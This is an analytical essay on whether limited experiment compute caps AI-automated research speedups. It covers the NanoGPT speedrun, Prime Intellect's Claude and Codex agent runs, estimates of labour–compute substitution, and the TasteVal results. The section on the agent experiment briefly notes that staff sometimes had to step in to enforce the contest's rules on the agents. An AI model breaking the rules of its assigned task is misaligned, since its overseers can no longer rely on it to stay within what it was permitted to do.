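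Other improvements had to wait for earlier work. The twelfth record was 30% faster because the contestant used FlexAttention, a software library that had just been released. Having more contestants wouldn't have brought the library out sooner. The third record introduced the Muon optimizer, which developers later used for much larger models, including Kimi K2. Several later ideas change one step of Muon, so they had to come after it.

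The order of changes also matters for tuning. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, can change when someone replaces the optimizer or the batch schedule, so a contestant who found the best value in 2024 might have to find it again in 2026.

The records alone can't show how large each of these groups is, because contestants measured each change on top of all the earlier ones. Finding out would require adding the changes in different orders, or removing them one at a time from the final version.

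Four records up to March 2026 credit both a person and an AI agent. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate improvements, but notes that recent human records were often similar. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without any contestant noticing. That kind of discovery should parallelize well, since a hundred agents can each inspect a different part of the program.

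### Ten thousand runs by two agents

In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect ran a much larger experiment on a different version of the contest. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spent two weeks trying to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents could change the optimizer and related settings, but not the model or the data.

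The agents did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, equivalent to about 42 chips running continuously for two weeks. Claude ended with a record of 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990, and Codex reached 2,950. However, people had beaten records the agents set in earlier sessions.

The agents were good at combining known methods and searching for the best settings, but bad at finding new methods. In one session, Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a check for novelty, and neither agent improved on the baseline. To keep making progress, both needed new ideas from human contestants, who were publishing improved optimizers at the same time. Prime Intellect calls the experiment a lower bound on what agents could do, because its staff set it up rather casually.

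The logs also show that methods tried one after another don't always depend on each other. NorMuon and MuonEq are closely related. NorMuon rescales the numbers after a certain step of Muon, MuonEq rescales them before it, and neither needs the other's result. Yet Codex first tried MuonEq about 74 hours after NorMuon. A larger team could have tested both on the same day, so the delay came from how one agent arranged its work.

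The delay with another method, Contra-Muon, was different because neither agent reliably checked for new public proposals during a run. A human contestant had proposed the method, and Claude found it only because the staff restarted the agent, which then looked at the newest proposals. More agents would have helped only if at least one of them had kept checking.

Some changes also interfered with one another. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove parts of its final combination one at a time and retune some settings, the result improved by about 20 steps, because some parts were making it worse. The agents rejected some new optimizers without first adjusting the learning rate, so they may have discarded good ones. Testing each idea alone and keeping the winners would therefore miss some improvements and include some that don't work together.

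Extra chips weren't always useful either. Claude often stopped to wait for instructions, for about 22 hours in its first session, and left machines idle. Codex almost never stopped, but could spend hours trying small variations of the same settings. The staff intervened about a hundred times, mostly to check on the work, but sometimes to enforce the rules or to stop an agent from focusing too much on one method.

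None of this measures what happens as a team grows, which is the test Trammell proposed. METR wrote in April 2026 that there was no public evidence of agents running at scale on this kind of task, so nobody knew how progress would depend on a large budget. Prime Intellect ran agents at scale a month later, but used the same two main agents throughout. After the first session, it let each start up to 50 helpers instead of 6. It also changed the instructions and gave the agents their earlier results, so the later records can't be credited to the extra helpers.

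## Whether better ideas can replace computing power in experiments

Prime Intellect's agents used about 1.4 chip-hours per experiment, because the model they were training was tiny. An experiment with 1% of the compute of GPT-6 Astra's training run would take about 7.5 million chip-hours on H100s running at 35% of their peak rate. A company with a million AI researchers will rarely run short of chips for testing their ideas if tiny experiments are informative enough, but if the researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, most of them will be waiting for chips, however well they divide up the work.

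Researchers who are short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute.

### From perfect substitutes to fixed proportions

If a month of one researcher's thought always saves 1,000 chip-hours of experiments, no matter how many researchers there are, then labour and compute are perfect substitutes and σ is infinite. A company could then replace all its experiments with enough thinking. If instead every researcher needs exactly 1,000 chip-hours a month to test ideas, neither researchers nor chips are any use alone, and σ is 0.

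Real research presumably falls somewhere between these extremes. For the cases in between, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form Tadepalli used for Anthropic's acceleration.

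The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when a company adds researchers but keeps its experiment compute fixed. It gives labour and compute equal weight and ignores duplicated work. The values of σ are rounded.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
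| 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 500 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. But if a company only doubled its staff, the effect would be nearly the same whether σ was 0.5 or 2.58.

### What σ implies for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu put this formula into the growth model in place of the number of researchers. AI does the research, the number of AI researchers rises with algorithmic efficiency, and the company gets no new chips. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on σ:

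- If σ is above 1, labour can increasingly take over from compute, and the condition is φ + λ > 1. This is the same as r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, or (1 − γ)r > 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is also a third, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress can accelerate only if φ > 1. A fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion too, without any help from AI, and Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

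These conditions describe the long run. In the model, a lasting explosion is impossible at σ = 0.91, but research effort could still rise about a thousandfold first, so a σ just below 1 would make little difference in the first few years. Progress would slow down afterward, because improvements keep getting harder to find and the company can't run more experiments to find them.

### Two estimates from the same data

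To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep costs down will buy more compute per employee, and it will buy a lot more if compute is a good substitute for people. In symbols,

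ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The result was σ = 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when the relative price of compute halves.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of what researchers need. As the largest models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them, so they replaced K with the number of experiments near the size of the frontier model:

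E = xK/T

T is the compute used to train the frontier model, and x reflects how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If they can trust an experiment a thousandth the size of the real run, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

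An invented example shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, while a company's research compute per employee and the size of its training runs both grow eightfold. If we measure raw compute, halving the price led the company to use eight times as much per employee, and since 8 is 2³, σ is 3. If we measure frontier experiments instead, each one takes eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much relative to wages. The company still runs just as many per employee despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

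Random error doesn't explain the gap, because the estimates are on opposite sides of 1, each about two and a half standard errors away after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ. It changes the estimate completely, which favours counting experiments instead.

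However, the estimate based on experiments depends more heavily on the worst data. The companies don't publish a history of their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes K/T constant, so every company is assumed to run the same number of frontier experiments every year, and only headcount varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

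The true ratio probably isn't constant. If it were, using the wrong one would do little harm, because the equation's constant would absorb the error. But by Denain and Wu's figures, other research compute cost about 9 times as much as the final training runs at OpenAI and only about 3 times as much at MiniMax. The ratio can also change quickly within one company. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

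Other problems are that the headcounts include staff who don't do research and that many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the study's findings inconclusive. That seems right. The study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models.

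### How low the ceiling could be

Critics of a software intelligence explosion lack good data from AI companies, so they have borrowed estimates from other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. Davidson, who replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), has heard of other economic estimates that imply limits between 2 and 100 times.

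He first objects that the ratio of labour to capital differs only about twofold between the factories in such studies, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Nobody has tested the formula over that range. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might make such changes in days or weeks.

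The factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. This is a good reason to doubt that a sixfold speedup is the most that unlimited superhuman researchers could achieve, although eight people's guesses are weak evidence.

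Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30, so he concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Because he derives σ from his guess about the maximum speed-up, his value isn't independent evidence about that maximum. He estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

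### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's stronger argument is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the number of experiments isn't really fixed. The sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of those because they also make the frontier model more capable.

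Davidson replies that the number of frontier-sized training runs the world's chips could complete has been falling for a decade without any obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress. The total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold. At those rates, the number of possible runs falls by a third every year. This is a good point, but it has two weaknesses. The leading companies may have acquired a growing share of the chips, in which case their researchers faced less of a shortage. And estimates of algorithmic progress are so uncertain that a moderate slowdown could easily have gone unnoticed.

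Some important discoveries, such as the first Transformer and Muon, came from small training runs. But the computing power used in those runs doesn't include the failed attempts, or the larger tests that convinced developers to rely on the methods. A researcher may be able to try a hundred promising optimizers with little computing power and still need several large runs to learn which ones keep working in a large model.

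Methods that help only at scale are the hardest case for small experiments. Researchers can extend a trend from several small sizes, as in the comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM, but the result is uncertain. AI researchers might get better at this extrapolation. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, that would raise x and give the company more useful experiments from the same chips. But even a large x wouldn't affect whether an explosion happens unless it kept rising.

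AI researchers could also concentrate on work that needs few large experiments, such as better scaffolds or more efficient code. Davidson argues that there may be several routes to superintelligence, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. That is true if a single route can reach superintelligence on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the possibility that AI speeds up only some of the necessary work. If half the cost of training a model comes from a part that AI can optimize cheaply, removing that cost entirely only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up temporarily, then depend on the part that is expensive to test.

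Compute might also limit the benefits of a discovery after researchers have tested it. The same paper gives an extreme example, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a model's capability equals the smaller of A, the quality of its algorithms, and T, its training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. Even researchers who could predict the result of every experiment would soon need more chips to make further progress.

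### How well AI chooses experiments

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how good AI was at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this by separating the choice of experiments from the coding. A model acting as the researcher describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carries it out in every run, using a single H100. The researcher reads the results and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

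The eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In it, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict clean text well in all nine.

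Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task, with the same coding agent and limits, and their best attempt set the standard for it. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models seem to reach a good result much faster than older ones, but they seem only somewhat better at finding an excellent one.

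The chip runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 cuts the time per experiment by more than half rather than reducing the number of chips needed. This makes the multiplier more valuable for a long sequence of experiments, which extra chips can't shorten.

### What the result means for σ

A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect in the formula as 2.3 times the experiment compute. If σ is below 1, it raises the ceiling on research effort 2.3-fold. So even with fixed proportions, progress could continue on the same chips for as long as AI kept getting better at choosing experiments. This supports Davidson's point about better researchers, but it isn't an estimate of σ, which concerns how much a company gains from adding research labour of the same quality.

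One of Jaffe and Sherburn's smaller tests comes closer. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, writing at least 200,000 tokens unless the current experiment finished first. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, while the total cost of a run rose by 53%. The interval for the efficiency figure is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. A single comparison also gives only one rate of exchange between thinking and experiments. Finding σ requires knowing how fast that rate worsens as the model thinks more and tests less.

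Thinking replaces an experiment most directly when the researcher can predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs. The baseline was a simple guess that each score would equal the previous one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the lowest error possible given the randomness in training. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. However, these experiments were small, and results at untried scales may be much harder to predict.

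The tasks are also easier than frontier research in ways that matter here. Each comes with a quick, reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and took away the data for checking progress, and the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. (The experts never tried this version, so they might have done worse too.)

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. With 40 hours on one chip, combining known methods may be the best strategy. The experiment doesn't test whether models could make a discovery like the Transformer.

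The researcher in these tests doesn't choose the problem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that part of research judgement. Models wrote proposals from the literature available in 2025, which were then compared with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched human research communities in broad directions but were far behind in concrete approaches. Agreement with scientists is an imperfect measure, because they don't always work on the best problems. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all of the models' research judgement is improving as fast as their ability to choose experiments.

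That assumption matters for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, assuming that the trend continues and that other kinds of research judgement keep pace. The share of simulations in which better judgement alone produces an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. In a similar exercise with the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress could sustain itself under most of the plausible settings, but only if AI did all the research. If people still received a third of research spending, progress couldn't sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

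### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct way to measure σ would be for an AI company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this but notes that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents instead of people. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled, which would be cheaper still.

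A serious drawback of the survey is that no manager's guess is precise enough to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from one of 2.58. In the table at the start, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33% at the lower value and 47% at the higher. With a thousand times the researchers, the increases are twofold and 330-fold, so a useful experiment has to change the ratio of labour to compute enormously. Companies can make a change that large with AI agents but not with people.

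A good first test would repeat Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks with 4, 40 and 400 chip-hours, and vary how long the model thinks at each budget. If extra thinking helped much less when experiments were scarce, σ would be low. It would be best to start with a single agent per run, because a team also loses effort to duplicated work, which would mix the effects of σ and λ in the results.

This would measure σ only for small models. To find out whether experiments must grow as frontier models do, researchers could test methods that agents discovered on small budgets on a series of larger models. If most methods kept their advantage, and small runs correctly predicted which ones would fail, compute would be much less of a bottleneck than the estimate of −0.10 implies. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests. Those companies could also publish, at very little cost, how much compute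 they have used for experiments each year, which would replace the assumed one-third ratio with real data.
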